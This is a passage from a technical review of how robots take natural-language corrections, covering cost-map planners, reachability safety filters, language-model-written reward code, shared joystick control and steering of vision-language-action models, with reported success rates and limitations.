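In simulation, Sharma and colleagues' planner failed on 6.4 per cent of problems, even though it had the exact coordinates of the goal, because it got stuck in traps like the one at the vase. One correction solved 81 per cent of these problems, and a second raised that to 93 per cent. Overall success rose from 94 to 99 per cent.

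This was a fairly easy test of the correction, which only had to lead the robot out of the trap so that the planner could head for the coordinates again. When the sentence was the only description of the goal, the robot succeeded on 69 per cent of the problems that the planner could solve by itself and 29 per cent of those it couldn't, or 65 per cent overall.

Paths of more than 60 time steps were much harder than paths of fewer than 40. The table shows success on the solvable problems when the robot had only the sentence.

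| Instruction | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above an object | 86% | 83% | 40% |
| Below | 70% | 77% | 46% |
| Left of | 82% | 33% | 12% |
| Right of | 92% | 47% | 17% |
| Behind | 17% | 26% | 18% |

Changes of speed and simple directions such as "go left" always worked, and "stay away" worked 95 per cent of the time. Most failures came from a gap in the mask or a cost map that was wrong by a few pixels, and both are more likely on a longer path. Length doesn't explain the poor results for "behind", which failed on short paths too. Dependence on the robot's position doesn't seem to explain them either, because "in front of" also depends on it and succeeded 76 per cent of the time.

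Sharma and colleagues also removed parts of the system to see what each contributed. Without the sentence, success on the solvable problems fell from 69 to 4 per cent, so the network couldn't guess the goal from the picture alone. Without the picture, success fell to 33 per cent, and the remaining successes all came from basic commands that mention no object. Without the mask, it fell to 58 per cent, mostly because of failures on medium and long paths.

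On a real arm, the system handled new wording well, succeeding in 17 of 20 trials with phrases and object names that were not in its training data. Background clutter caused no failures in 15 trials. The system found only four of ten new objects. It could find a cup, a plate, a fork and a ketchup bottle, but not a screwdriver, a candle, a book, a banana, a pepper can or a pen. That is a reasonable result after training on four objects, but a household robot would need to do far better.

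With two identical objects on the table, the mask contained a separate path to each. The network couldn't choose between them, and the system didn't ask the user which object they meant.

Exact distances are also awkward to express in a cost map. *OVITA* (Maurya et al., 2025) changes the path directly rather than the cost, partly because earlier language methods couldn't handle precise corrections such as "Go left by 0.3".

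On the real arm, the planner checked for collisions with the table but not with the objects on it. Sharma and colleagues relied on the language cost to keep the arm away from those objects. This is risky because a planner will choose a path that hits an object if every alternative it considers has a higher cost.

### From a spoken hazard to a hard limit

In *Updating Robot Safety Representations Online from Natural Language Feedback*, Santos, Li and colleagues (2024) treat a hazard described aloud as a place the robot must never enter. They tested this on wheeled robots with sentences such as "Avoid the area surrounded by caution tape". A normal mapping system doesn't register caution tape, a coffee spill or an expensive rug as an obstacle, so someone has to point these out to the robot.

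Their system handles the sentence in four steps:

1. A vision-language model, OWLv2, finds what the sentence describes in the camera image and draws a box around it.
2. The system uses the camera's depth readings to project the box onto the floor.
3. It adds this area to the failure set, the set of states the robot must never enter.
4. It recalculates the states from which the robot can still avoid the failure set.

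The fourth step uses Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, a method from control theory. A robot rolling towards a spill may already be too close to avoid it, because it needs room to turn. For every state s (position and heading), the method calculates a value V(s), the smallest safety margin the robot will have from then on if it steers as well as possible and disturbances such as wheel slip push it in the worst direction. The robot can stay out of the hazard forever if V(s) is positive, but may end up in it however it steers if V(s) is negative.

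The reachability controller acts as a filter on the ordinary planner. While the robot is safely inside the positive region, the planner controls it. When the robot reaches the edge, the controller takes over and steers in the direction that increases V fastest. This method uses no weight, so the planner can't shorten the route by allowing a little of the hazard.

The robot is guaranteed to stay out of the failure set if it is still in a safe state when the update finishes, it moves as the model predicts, and the disturbances stay within the assumed limits. Recalculating from scratch would take too long, so the system starts from the previous values and adjusts them. In one simulation, the update took about three seconds. When the user spoke too late, the robot entered the forbidden area, and the controller could only try to get it out as fast as possible.

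Santos and colleagues tested the robot with the filter, with the spoken hazard, with both, and with neither. Only the version with both avoided the walls and the hazard in every test. The ordinary planner, given the spoken hazard but no filter, collided with something in a home gym and drove over a rug in a hallway. Avoiding the hazard can require a long detour. In the caution-tape test, the filtered robot took 26 seconds to reach its goal, while a robot that ignored the tape took 18.

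All of this protects only the area that OWLv2 marked, which may not be where the hazard is. Santos and colleagues tried different descriptions of the same exercise corner. With "floor mat and weights", the system marked an area 0.83 times the true size. With "exercise station", it marked 4.04 times the true size, which was most of the room. If the area is too large, the robot may find no way through. If the area leaves out part of the mat, the controller will let the robot drive onto that part, even though its mathematics is correct.

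The overlap between the marked and true areas was fairly low, partly because the system ignored distant pixels. Santos and colleagues found that the low overlap had little effect on the robot's behaviour, which depends mostly on what is nearby, but they say the vision-language model's output needs calibrating before anyone can give assurances about the constraint itself. Kim and colleagues note more generally that a guarantee for one layer of a robot doesn't extend to the whole system. In this case the formal proof covers the controller, and the evidence that the hazard is in the right place comes from eight phrases in two simulated rooms.

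In *NavPatch* (2026), a vision-language model corrects the map without a person saying anything. To guard against such errors, the system changes the map only after confirming each sighting.

### Wider limits with weaker guarantees

*From Words to Safety* (Feng, Zhang and Bansal, 2025) extends the approach to sentences that aren't about forbidden areas. For each correction, a language model fills in a form with fields for the object, the distance to keep and the maximum speed. "Move slowly around the bed" becomes a speed limit near the bed. The model can also turn a statement like "Fruits can fall from the trees" into a usable constraint.

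Feng and colleagues also replaced the box around a hazard with a more exact outline. In tests with areas to avoid, their robot obeyed the constraint in every run, compared with 70 per cent for Santos and colleagues' method. Overlarge hazard areas caused 5 per cent of runs to time out with the new method and 45 per cent with the older one. Both robots used Feng and colleagues' controller, so the comparison tests how the methods locate hazards, not the older controller's guarantee.

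They gave up that guarantee for flexibility. Their filter simulates a sample of possible movements a short way ahead and looks for one that stays safe, so it can miss a danger beyond that distance or a safe movement it did not sample. This is less worrying in practice because the robot is a slow, wheeled machine that can brake within a few steps. A missed detection still leads to the wrong limits. Vague warnings also made the robot overcautious. With sentences such as the one about falling fruit, it always obeyed but reached its goal in only 60 per cent of runs.

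Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2026) apply the idea to robot arms in *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters*. They note that telling a VLA what to avoid may have little effect on its movements, which is a reason to put a separate filter around it. Their filter is a single network that takes the camera images and the sentence saying what to avoid, and estimates whether the next action is safe. Santos and colleagues' method has to recalculate the safe region after each new hazard, whereas this network can respond to a new sentence immediately. But its safety values are learned estimates, and Tabbara and colleagues say that it does not guarantee safety.

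When an arm had to place a block without touching certain objects, the filter reduced the share of runs with a collision from 76 to 46 per cent, but task success fell from 100 to 40 per cent. Giving the filter the exact position of every object raised task success to 60 per cent and left collisions at 46 per cent, so poor vision can't explain all the failures. In a separate test, where the controller steered the arm straight at the forbidden object, the arm hit it in 26 per cent of runs when the object was familiar from training and 52 per cent when it was new.

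The filter learned from a simple distance formula, which wouldn't work for a spilled drink or an unstable stack. Tabbara and colleagues therefore tested whether eleven vision-language models could recognise a violation from camera images. The most accurate, Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6, detected 56 per cent of violations. RoboBrain2.0-32B detected 86 per cent, but also reported a violation in 64 per cent of scenes without one.

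## Turning a correction into a reward function with a language model

Sharma and colleagues had to train their cost-map networks on sentences about four household objects. A general-purpose language model can already interpret words like "higher" and "moonwalk", but its training data contains few examples of motor commands, and it writes them badly. *Language to Rewards for Robotic Skill Synthesis* (Yu, Gileadi and colleagues, 2023) puts a reward function between the language model and the motors. The model writes a few lines of reward code that set targets for the robot, and a controller works out the movement. The model revises this code in response to a correction.

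For a simulated robot dog, the system works in three steps:

1. A language model, the Motion Descriptor, reads the user's sentence and fills in a template. The template has blanks with default values, such as a torso height of 0.3 metres, and optional lines such as how high to lift each foot.
2. Another language model, the Reward Coder, turns the completed template into code. It can call only functions that the researchers wrote.
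3. The Motion Controller plans a short way ahead and replans at every step, as Sharma and colleagues' planner does, but it looks for the highest total reward instead of the lowest total cost.

Because the controller replans continuously, new reward code takes effect immediately, so the user can watch the result and comment again.

The Reward Coder made worse mistakes without the template. When the task was to open a drawer, it often rewarded an open drawer but not moving the hand to the handle. In one published reply to an instruction to stand upright on two feet, it raised the dog's torso to 60 centimetres but kept the torso level.

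### The formula

The reward has a fixed form:

R(s, a) = − Σ_i w_i · n_i(r_i(s, a, ψ_i))

- s is the state, such as the position and speed of the dog's torso and feet, and a is the action.
- i numbers the terms, and Σ adds them up.
- r_i is the residual, the gap between what the robot is doing and what the term asks for. It is zero when the term is fully satisfied.
- ψ_i is the term's parameter, usually a target such as a height or a speed.
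- n_i is a norm, which turns the residual into a penalty that is never negative and is smallest when the residual is zero. Yu and colleagues square the residual.
- w_i is the weight, a number of zero or more that sets how much the term counts.

The minus sign turns the penalties into a reward, so the best possible score is zero. For torso height, the residual is h − ψ, the actual height minus the target.

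### "Lift it even higher"

In one of Yu and colleagues' evaluation tasks, the dog is told to lift its front right paw and then to "Lift it even higher". The correction changes a single parameter ψ, the target height of that paw, and leaves the other terms unchanged.

Suppose the first instruction set the paw's target at 20 centimetres and the dog reached it, so the penalty is zero. The correction raises the target to 30. With the default weight of 2 for foot height, the same posture now has a penalty of 2 × 10² = 200, and the controller lifts the paw until the penalty disappears. (Apart from the default weights, the numbers in this example are invented.)

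Here, the correction replaces the old target, so the robot doesn't have to trade off "20 centimetres" against "30 centimetres". Sharma and colleagues' system would instead have added a new cost map to the old costs.

A conflict can still arise with a different term. Suppose the user had first told the dog to crouch, which set the torso's target height at 15 centimetres with the default weight of 1. If the paw can rise no more than 6 centimetres above the middle of the torso, it can reach at most 21 centimetres in that crouch, so a paw height of 20 was possible but 30 isn't.

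| Posture | Torso height (target 15) | Paw height (target 30) | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in the crouch | 15 | 21 | 0 + 162 = 162 |
| Compromise | 21 | 27 | 36 + 18 = 54 |
| Lift the paw fully | 24 | 30 | 81 + 0 = 81 |

The controller chooses the compromise, which meets neither target. If the user says "higher" again and the model raises the paw's target to 36, the best posture has the torso at 25 centimetres and the paw at 31. The torso is now most of the way to its normal standing height of 30, although nobody told the dog to stop crouching.

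A person would probably mention the problem. The Motion Descriptor's prompt tells it to assume that the robot can do anything, the Reward Coder's tells it to use its best judgement when unsure of a value, and neither includes an option to ask the user a question. The functions for the dog also take targets but no weights, and the code can't switch off the torso-height term, so the model can only settle the conflict by choosing different targets. Letting the model control the weights would help but has its own risks, as the crash in Martinez-Baselga and colleagues' driving tests showed.

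However, the other terms stay as they were only if the model copies them into each new reply. The Motion Descriptor has to write out the whole description each time, even if only a few lines change, and in the published conversations every reply resets the reward and builds it again. In one conversation, the user tells a robot hand to put an apple in a drawer while keeping the drawer open, and the code includes a term for the open drawer. The user then tells the hand to release the apple and move away. The new code drops the drawer term and contains only one term, which sends the hand to its resting position. This probably did no harm, since a drawer with nothing touching it stays open, but losing an instruction such as "stay away from the vase" might be worse.

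### Teaching a robot dog to moonwalk

Yu and colleagues also published the full reward code for a conversation in which a user uses four instructions to teach the simulated dog to moonwalk.

| What the user asked for | What changed in the reward code |
|---|---|
| Stand upright on the back feet | Torso at 0.65 metres and tilted up by 90 degrees, front paws at 0.65 metres, back feet on the ground |
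| Stop holding the front paws at a set height | The height targets for the front paws disappear |
| Do a moonwalk | The torso moves backwards at 0.2 metres per second, and the back feet step with a backward swing |
| Walk backwards while the feet seem to step forwards, at 0.5 metres per second | The speed rises to 0.5, and the swing changes from −0.2 to 0.2 |

The second and fourth instructions are corrections of different kinds. The second removes a requirement on the height of the front paws that the user never asked for. The model had added it, presumably because a standing human's arms are off the ground. Sharma and colleagues' system couldn't drop a constraint partway through a task, but here the code omits the requirement.

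The fourth correction repairs a misunderstanding. The model had written an ordinary backward walk, and the user explained what a moonwalk is. The new code changes only the two numbers that the user's explanation concerns. It helped that the user could say exactly what the feet were doing wrong, rather than only that the dance looked odd.

The moonwalk demonstration shows that a conversation can work, but Yu and colleagues give no success rate for it, so we can't tell from it how often such conversations fail.

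### What the success rates measure

The main evaluation used 17 simulated tasks, nine for the dog and eight for a robot arm with a five-fingered hand. GPT-4 wrote the reward code ten times for each task, and the researchers ran each version 50 times. They report that the system reliably handled 90 per cent of the tasks, compared with 50 per cent for Code-as-Policies, where the language model writes a program from fixed skills such as "walk" or "close the hand". The fixed skills were enough for touching an object or sitting down but not for less familiar movements.

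Only two of the 17 tasks contain a follow-up instruction. One is "Lift it even higher". The other has the dog lift one paw, then the diagonally opposite paw, and then spin, which adds to the task rather than correcting it. The follow-ups were also scripted, so the dog received "Lift it even higher" however high its paw already was. The 90 per cent figure is therefore good evidence that a language model can turn a first instruction into a working reward, but it provides very little evidence about corrections.

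The researchers' pass-rate curves also overstate success in ordinary use, because they count a task as solved if any of several versions of the code works, whereas a user who makes a correction gets one reply.

In ten attempts at each task on a real arm, the system picked up an apple seven times, picked up a Rubik's cube seven times and opened a drawer eight times. Each task was again given as a first instruction rather than a correction.

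### What the reward can't express

Engineers have to write a new template for each type of robot, and the language model can only adjust the reward terms in that template, so it can't express a correction about anything the template leaves out. Yu and colleagues give the example of "walk gracefully". A user could try to break this down into slower steps and a steadier torso, but many people who can recognise a graceful walk couldn't describe one. The researchers suggest letting users show a video instead.

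Similarly, the controller for the real arm found fast, acrobatic movements that worked in simulation but that the hardware could not perform, so the researchers wrote an extra term by hand to keep the arm slow and steady. A user could not have created that term by saying "more gently".

The system also couldn't change the reward over time. "Lift the apple, then pass it to the other hand" needs one reward until the apple is in the air and another afterwards, so the user had to wait and give the second half as a new instruction.

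Even a reward that includes the right terms can produce the wrong behaviour. *Towards Autonomous Reinforcement Learning for Real-World Robotic Manipulation with Large Language Models* (Turcato, Iovino and colleagues, 2025) discusses a reward that a language model might write for pushing an object to a target. The reward is the negative of the object's distance to the target, plus a bonus whenever the robot is touching the object. In a simplified test, a learner did worse with a bonus of 10 than with a bonus of 1. The bonus was the same at every position, and the larger one made the differences in distance very small by comparison.

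With a bonus, the robot can also earn more by stopping short of the target than by reaching it. Suppose a user says "keep hold of the cup", and the model adds a bonus of 1 for every step in which the robot holds it. An attempt lasts up to 100 steps but ends when the cup reaches the target. If the robot stops 0.2 metres away and holds the cup there, it earns 0.8 per step (the bonus minus the distance), or nearly 80 in total. Finishing in ten steps would earn it less than 10, so the robot will follow the correction but never deliver the cup.

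Turcato and colleagues deal with this by adding a final reward for success that is at least ten times what the robot could collect along the way, which would be 1,000 here. This requires a reliable test for success, which the language model also writes.

Yu and colleagues' formula contains only penalties, so a robot can't collect bonuses by stalling. But the robot could still meet a target in an odd way, such as raising a paw by rearing up, if the penalty for tilting its torso is small enough.

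### Revising the reward between training runs

Text2Reward and Eureka, two other systems from the same period, drop the fixed terms and let the language model write the reward function freely. But both use reinforcement learning, in which a policy improves by trial and error, so a revised reward has no effect until a new policy has trained on it. Yu and colleagues' controller responds faster, changing the robot's movement as soon as the code is ready.

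*A Large Language Model-Driven Reward Design Framework via Dynamic Feedback* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2024) compares the two. In Text2Reward, a person studies what the trained robot does and critiques it, the language model revises the reward code, and training begins again. The system can also write a reward without human comments.

Eureka's standard loop runs without a person. In each of five rounds, the language model writes 16 reward functions. The system trains a policy with each one, picks the reward function whose policy scores best on a known measure of success, and gives the model the training results as feedback for the next round. This suits tasks whose success a program can measure, but not a correction like "lift it even higher", where only the user knows how high is high enough.

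Sun and colleagues' own system, CARD, also replaces human comments with automatic ones, and adds a check that saves training time. It keeps a record of successful and failed attempts. Before training on a revised reward, it calculates the average reward per step that each recorded attempt would have received. If the successful attempts don't generally score higher than the failures, CARD sends the reward back to the language model with an explanation. CARD did about as well as or better than expert-written rewards on 10 of 12 simulated tasks.

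The same check could catch a mistranslated correction before a robot acts on it, but the stored attempts would need new labels first. When a user says "lift it even higher", they are rejecting the attempts that previously counted as successes.

Turcato and colleagues' 2025 system is designed to get the reward right on the first attempt. The user describes the task and what counts as success and failure, and the policy trains once. If the description was wrong, the user has to start again.

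### Learning to need fewer corrections

*Learning to Learn Faster from Human Feedback with Language Model Predictive Control* (Liang, Xia and colleagues, 2024) measured corrections directly. In the study, 35 people who were neither engineers nor researchers taught simulated robots 78 tasks by chat. The five kinds of robot included a robot dog and a pair of arms. After each message, a language model wrote reward code, the robot moved, and the person commented on its behaviour. The session ended when the person judged the task done or had given seven rounds of feedback.

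Their system removes two of the earlier limits by letting the model set a weight for each term and write several rewards in sequence, with a condition for moving from one to the next. To pass an apple between two grippers, the code rewards lifting the apple until it is 25 centimetres up, then rewards bringing it to the other gripper and sets the weight for the first gripper to zero.

The researchers then trained the model, a version of Google's PaLM 2, on 299 successful conversations. In LMPC-Rollouts, the model learns to predict the rest of a conversation, including what the person will say next. When a real user sends a message, the model generates eight possible continuations. The system picks the one that reaches success in the fewest turns and uses its first piece of code, then repeats the process after the next message. In a simpler version, LMPC-Skip, the model learns to predict the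 final code directly.

The table shows results on tasks that were not in the training data. The retrieval method leaves the model unchanged and adds similar past conversations to its prompt. The last column is calculated from the two before it.

| Model | Success overall | On the first instruction | After at least one more message | Share of first failures later put right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 39.4% | 17.5% | 21.9% | 27% |
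| Retrieval | 51.9% | 27.9% | 24.0% | 33% |
| LMPC-Skip | 59.4% | 41.7% | 17.8% | 31% |
| LMPC-Rollouts | 66.3% | 34.8% | 31.5% | 48% |

LMPC-Skip was the best at following first instructions, and much of its gain is unrelated to corrections. LMPC-Rollouts was the best at recovering from initial failures, fixing almost half of them, although the untrained model had more failures to fix and some of those were presumably easy. Liang and colleagues suggest using LMPC-Skip for the first reply and LMPC-Rollouts after that.

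The reported average number of corrections fell from 2.4 to 1.9. These figures count every message in a successful session, including the first instruction, so the number of actual corrections fell from about 1.4 to 0.9. They also exclude failed sessions, which tended to be the longest.

The results look worse when measured by how often people thought the robot had responded properly to their latest comment. For replies after the first, this rate rose from 18.1 per cent to 26.5 per cent with the best model, so roughly three out of four follow-up messages still didn't get the response the person wanted. Long failed sessions pull the success rate down, but corrections matter most in those sessions.

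How people phrase their corrections also seems to matter. Liang and colleagues labelled the conversations of the most successful users, about a quarter of the total, and had the model treat every new user as one of them. In tests on two of the robots, removing this step lowered success on new tasks by 10.5 percentage points for LMPC-Rollouts and 26.1 for LMPC-Skip. Training only on the top users' conversations also worked less well than training on everyone's with the labels.

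Some of the improvement carried over to robots the model had not been trained on. After training on three of the robots, LMPC-Rollouts had a success rate 31.5 points higher than the untrained model on the other two, whose code uses different functions.

On real robots, LMPC-Rollouts raised average success from 53.8 to 75 per cent over eight tasks, but successful sessions took 2.9 messages with both the trained and untrained models. With only four or five sessions per task, the tests could easily have missed a small reduction. Improvement also varied widely between tasks. The robot dog learned to hop in every session with the trained model and in a quarter of sessions with the untrained one, but it learned to hop while turning in only a quarter of sessions with either.

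## Steering a movement while it is under way

Sometimes a robot has the right goal and the user only wants to change its next few movements. Suppose an arm has carried a book to the correct gap on a shelf, with a few millimetres to spare on either side, but is holding the book at a slight angle. The user needs the gripper to tilt so that the arm can continue the task.

Cui and colleagues built LILAC for such cases. It uses shared control, an approach from assistive robotics in which a person and a learned model jointly determine each movement. A wheelchair user may have a joystick with two axes, while a robot's gripper can move in three directions and rotate around three axes. Users usually work around this by switching modes, so that the joystick slides the gripper in one mode and tilts it in another, but they find this tiring and imprecise. In LILAC, the user's sentence determines how the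 joystick moves the gripper.

### Two numbers in, six numbers out

LILAC calculates each movement as

a = B · z

- z is the joystick's position, which is two numbers.
- B is the basis matrix, a table of six rows and two columns. A neural network calculates it from the sentence and the current positions of the arm and the objects.
- a is the resulting movement of the gripper, which is six numbers.

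Each column of B is the movement that one joystick axis produces. Suppose the arm is carrying the book towards the shelf, and the first column contains 0.8 for "forwards", 0.6 for "up" and zeros elsewhere. If the user pushes the first axis halfway (0.5), the gripper moves 0.4 forwards and 0.3 up. The user then says "tilt down a little bit". The first column now contains 1 for "tilt" and zeros elsewhere, so the same push tilts the gripper by 0.5 and does nothing else. (The numbers are invented.)

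When the joystick is at rest, z is zero and the arm stays still whatever B contains, so a sentence alone never moves it. If the network has misunderstood a correction, the user can find out by pushing the joystick gently, then let go. However, the user can only combine B's two columns at any moment, so they can't make a movement that needs three independent adjustments at once.

The training data contains no joystick positions, because the demonstrators moved the arm by hand. During training, an extra network compresses each recorded movement into two numbers, and B rebuilds the original six numbers from them. Training reduces the squared difference between the original and the rebuilt movement. The rebuilt movement is close to the original only if B's columns cover the movements that demonstrators made in that situation after that sentence. After training, the researchers discard the extra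 network, and the joystick supplies the two numbers. The model has only 188,000 parameters and trains on a laptop.

### One sentence at a time

LILAC keeps the user's corrections in a stack, with the newest on top. When that correction is no longer needed, the user presses a button to remove it and restore the previous controls. The system therefore doesn't have to infer how long a correction should apply.

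LILAC's network receives only the sentence on top of the stack. Co-Reyes and colleagues' agent did much worse when it received only the latest correction, because it lost track of its progress. LILAC can ignore earlier sentences because the person remembers the task and holds the joystick, but it can't interpret "no, the other way" or "undo that", which depend on something said earlier.

A gate determines how much the scene matters. "Towards the blue marker" means nothing without the marker's position, but "tilt down a little bit" means the same anywhere. The language model GPT-3 reads each sentence and sets a value α to 1 if the scene matters and 0 if it doesn't. The network then uses

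h = α · h_state + (1 − α) · b

where h_state encodes the positions of the arm and the objects, and b is a fixed vector learned in training. When α is 0, the positions drop out and the sentence produces the same matrix everywhere. Without the gate, the researchers would have had to demonstrate "to the left" from many positions for the network to learn that the position is irrelevant. With it, one demonstration is enough.

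Cui and colleagues considered simply counting the objects a sentence names instead of prompting GPT-3, but that rule would miss the object in "no, the blue!", which refers to it without naming it. They limited themselves to ten minutes for writing the GPT-3 prompt and checked it on five sentences.

LILAC also replaces every new sentence with the most similar one from its training data. This prevents a small change in wording from producing an erratic movement, which is a risk with so few examples. However, it also means LILAC can only treat an unfamiliar correction as a familiar one. "Tilt down a lot" would probably produce the same controls as "tilt down a little bit", though this does little harm when the user decides how far to push.

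### Twelve people at a desk

Cui and colleagues tested LILAC with 12 university students, four of whom had operated a robot remotely before. The five tasks ranged from throwing away crumpled paper to watering a plant, with marbles in place of water. Each student attempted three tasks, twice with each of three systems: LILAC, an imitation policy that moved the arm by itself, and LILA, an earlier joystick system that takes one instruction and no corrections.

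LILAC had the highest success rate at every stage of the tasks: reaching the object, grasping it, carrying it to its destination and finishing. Its lead over both other systems was statistically significant at the last three stages. The students also rated it significantly higher on six of seven survey measures, including ease of use. In one set of example runs, users had to open a drawer by a small knob. The imitation policy never reached the drawer. LILA and LILAC both reached it and got stuck at the knob, but only LILAC's user could correct the grip and finish.

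The researchers say LILAC can learn complex tasks from 10 to 20 demonstrations. They recorded 50 demonstrations of complete tasks, an average of ten per task, and spent less than two hours demonstrating corrections. All three systems trained on the same data, so the comparison with LILA is informative, but the comparison with the imitation policy is less so because a policy that acts alone typically needs hundreds or thousands of demonstrations.

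Some students soon gave up on the controls for the original instruction and did most of the task through corrections, moving one axis at a time, in effect switching modes again with sentences instead of a button. "Tilt" and "rotate" also caused confusion, because some students used the words from their own viewpoint and others from the robot's.

### A stream of commands

*Interactive Language* (Lynch, Wahid and colleagues, 2022) does not use a joystick. Its policy takes recent camera images and the latest sentence, and outputs a new movement five times a second. It handles corrections like any other command, so "nudge the triangle left a bit" replaces the command before it.

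The policy had to learn a wide variety of small commands. Operators pushed plastic blocks around a board by remote control for 2,700 hours, with only loose goals to follow. Then 64 annotators watched the videos, marked where each recognisable action began and ended, and wrote a command for it. This produced about 299,000 clips, averaging six seconds, with 87,000 different commands. About 83 per cent of the commands written for these clips referred to an object or a location, almost the same share as among the commands people later gave the robot. For clips cut at random, the share was 47 per cent.

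The 93.5 per cent success rate, estimated from ten attempts at each of 20 randomly chosen commands, measures how well the robot obeys a single short sentence. Another test is more relevant to steering. In it, a person used sentences to guide the arm through a longer job, such as grouping all the blocks by colour. The arm reached the goal in 85 per cent of 60 attempts when the person could speak at any time, but succeeded only 25 per cent of the time when the person had to commit to a list of commands in advance.

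The live speakers gave 15 commands on average, compared with 6.5 on the fixed lists, so some of the gain came from giving more commands. But corrections help largely because speakers can add commands as problems arise. A block slips or turns when the arm pushes it at a single point, and nobody can list the right remedies beforehand.

One person could also guide four robots at once, because each could work unattended for a few seconds. The set-up was simple, though, because each arm held a short plastic pipe and moved it in a flat plane above eight blocks, which required only two dimensions of movement. A joystick could have driven the arm directly, so the set-up did not involve the problem that LILAC solves, which is controlling six dimensions of movement with two dimensions of input.

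### Overwriting the robot's next phrase

Belkhale, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *RT-H*, applied verbal steering to a robot that moves in three dimensions. RT-H is a VLA with 55 billion parameters, built in the same way as Google's earlier RT-2. Where RT-2 goes directly from the task to a movement, RT-H has an intermediate step in words:

π(a, z | o, g) = π_h(z | o, g) · π_l(a | o, g, z)

Here o is the camera image, g is the task (such as "close the pistachio jar"), z is a short phrase and a is the movement. The first part, π_h, outputs a phrase such as "move arm forward". The second part, π_l, turns that phrase into exact changes of position, rotation and grip. The same network does both, with a different prompt for each.

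A person can press a key and type a replacement for z, the phrase describing the robot's current movement. The interface can show z so the user knows what the robot was about to do. Replacing it leaves the task g unchanged, whereas a correction to a high-level planner would change the step the robot is working on. At regular intervals, the interface prompts the user to keep their phrase, enter a new one or hand control back to the robot.

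Belkhale and colleagues found that people labelled small robot motions unreliably, partly because the camera angle misled them about direction, so they wrote a program that creates descriptive phrases from recorded movements. It finds the dimensions in which the robot moved more than a set amount and lists them, largest first, as in "move arm forward and close gripper". This gave more than 2,500 phrases without manual labelling.

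In RT-H, the same phrase produces different movements in different scenes. "Move arm left" brings a packet to a point just above a bowl in one task and a lid into place on a jar in another. LILAC's gate prevents this adjustment because "to the left" gives the same controls everywhere. RT-H could learn the difference because it was trained on 100,000 demonstrations.

On eight difficult tasks, with ten attempts at each, RT-H succeeded in 40 per cent of attempts and RT-2 in 25 per cent. Belkhale and colleagues report near-perfect success rates when a person corrected RT-H's phrases. This suggests that RT-H could usually carry out the right phrase and that most failures came from choosing the wrong one.

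The researchers then trained RT-H on 30 corrected runs per task, mainly updating how it chose phrases. Its success rate without help rose to 63 per cent. When they gave RT-2 the same number of runs corrected by remote control, its rate fell from 25 to 13 per cent. They suspect that the remote-control movements were too different from the original training data, whereas RT-H had produced its own corrective movements. However, RT-H got worse at one task. The robot would grasp a packet of oatmeal and then keep choosing "close gripper", a fault that was easy to identify because the phrase appeared on the screen.

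Typing the right phrase doesn't help if the second part of the model carries it out badly. If the user types "move arm left" and the arm overshoots the bowl, the user has to keep correcting it, which can be slower than remote control. Belkhale and colleagues say such errors were rare on familiar tasks and more likely on unfamiliar ones.

### Learning which words work

Many VLAs have no intermediate phrase to overwrite, so a user can only reword the instruction, which some VLAs largely ignore. Jeong, Swamy and Bajcsy (2026), in *Learning What to Say to Your VLA*, show how unpredictable the effect of rewording can be. Their robot arm put a green and a red cube in the correct baskets in 57 per cent of attempts when the instruction named the basket for each cube, but in 7 per cent when the instruction was to use "similar color baskets".

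Their solution leaves the VLA frozen, meaning that its weights don't change, and trains a second policy to talk to it. This language policy is a small vision-language model that looks at the camera images and writes a new sentence each time the VLA plans its next movements. Training it takes four steps:

1. A model watches videos of the robot and describes what it is doing at each moment. The language policy learns to write similar descriptions.
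2. GPT-5.4 writes 16 variations of each sequence of descriptions, changing the verbs and the names of objects.
3. The researchers try each sequence on the VLA and measure its improvement, Δ, which is the success rate with that sequence minus the rate with the original instruction. The language policy then trains on the best ones.
4. A small extra network learns to predict Δ from the first camera image and the instruction.

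The fourth step matters because new sentences can also make the robot perform worse. The simplest test, steering whenever the predicted improvement isn't negative, is unreliable because the prediction is often wrong in unfamiliar situations. Jeong and colleagues therefore calibrate the test with conformal prediction, the method KnowNo uses. They collect cases where steering did harm and choose a threshold that only about 10 per cent of such cases would pass.

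For example, with 19 harmful cases, the threshold would be the 18th lowest prediction. A new harmful case's prediction is equally likely to rank anywhere among the 20, and the case would pass only if it ranked in the top two. When a case fails the test, the VLA receives the original instruction.

The table shows results on the real arm, with 30 attempts in each cell. The last three columns use a reworded instruction.

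| Task | VLA alone, original wording | VLA alone, reworded | Steered, simple test | Steered, calibrated test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sort two cubes into baskets | 57% | 7% | 60% | 63% |
| Cube into mug, mug into basket | 37% | 17% | 70% | 70% |
| Marker and block onto a plate | 33% | 30% | 63% | 70% |
| Bowl onto microwave, close door | 73% | 67% | 47% | 70% |

Steering with the simple test lowered success in the microwave task by 20 points, and the calibrated test prevented this drop. With the original wording, steering using the calibrated test raised average success over the four tasks from 50 to 82.5 per cent.

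In simulation, steering helped more when a test decided whether to use it. Averaged over four kinds of scene, the VLA alone succeeded about 70 per cent of the time. Steering it in every case raised this to only 70.9 per cent, because the harm nearly cancelled the benefit. The simple test raised it to 75 per cent and the calibrated one to 76. The share of harmful cases in which the system steered anyway fell from 39 to 9 per cent in simulation and from 61 to 2 per cent on the real arm.

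As with KnowNo, the calibration holds only if new situations resemble those used for calibration. The system also runs the test only once, at the start, so it can't stop steering halfway if things go badly. New wording also can't give the VLA a skill it lacks. When Jeong and colleagues tried 13 new combinations of familiar steps in simulation, neither steering nor further training of the VLA ever succeeded on seven of them.

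The language policy can act much like a person giving corrections, although no person gave any in these tests. In one run, the robot placed the green cube in the correct basket and someone took it back out. The VLA alone put it in the wrong basket. The language policy wrote "Put the green block in the blue bin", and the arm recovered. In simulation, the success rate was 75 per cent when the instruction changed along the way and 71.3 per cent when it was rewritten only once, at the start.

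A similar policy might translate a user's correction into words that the VLA responds to, but Jeong and colleagues didn't test this. It would also slow the robot down, because writing each sentence takes about 0.2 seconds, which cuts how often the VLA can replan from 14.7 to 3.6 times per second.

### Waiting for the end of a chunk

A robot may not respond to a correction immediately, even if its vision-language-action model (VLA) can interpret it correctly. Large VLAs take too long to run before every small movement, so many of them output a chunk, a series of actions that the robot carries out before it runs the model again. A correction that arrives during a chunk has no effect until the next run.

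Ji, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Catch Me If You Can*, estimate the average delay before new information affects the robot as

T = T_update + (R / 2) · Δt

where T_update is the time the model needs to process the information, R is the number of actions between updates, and Δt is the duration of one action. The R is halved because the information arrives, on average, halfway through.

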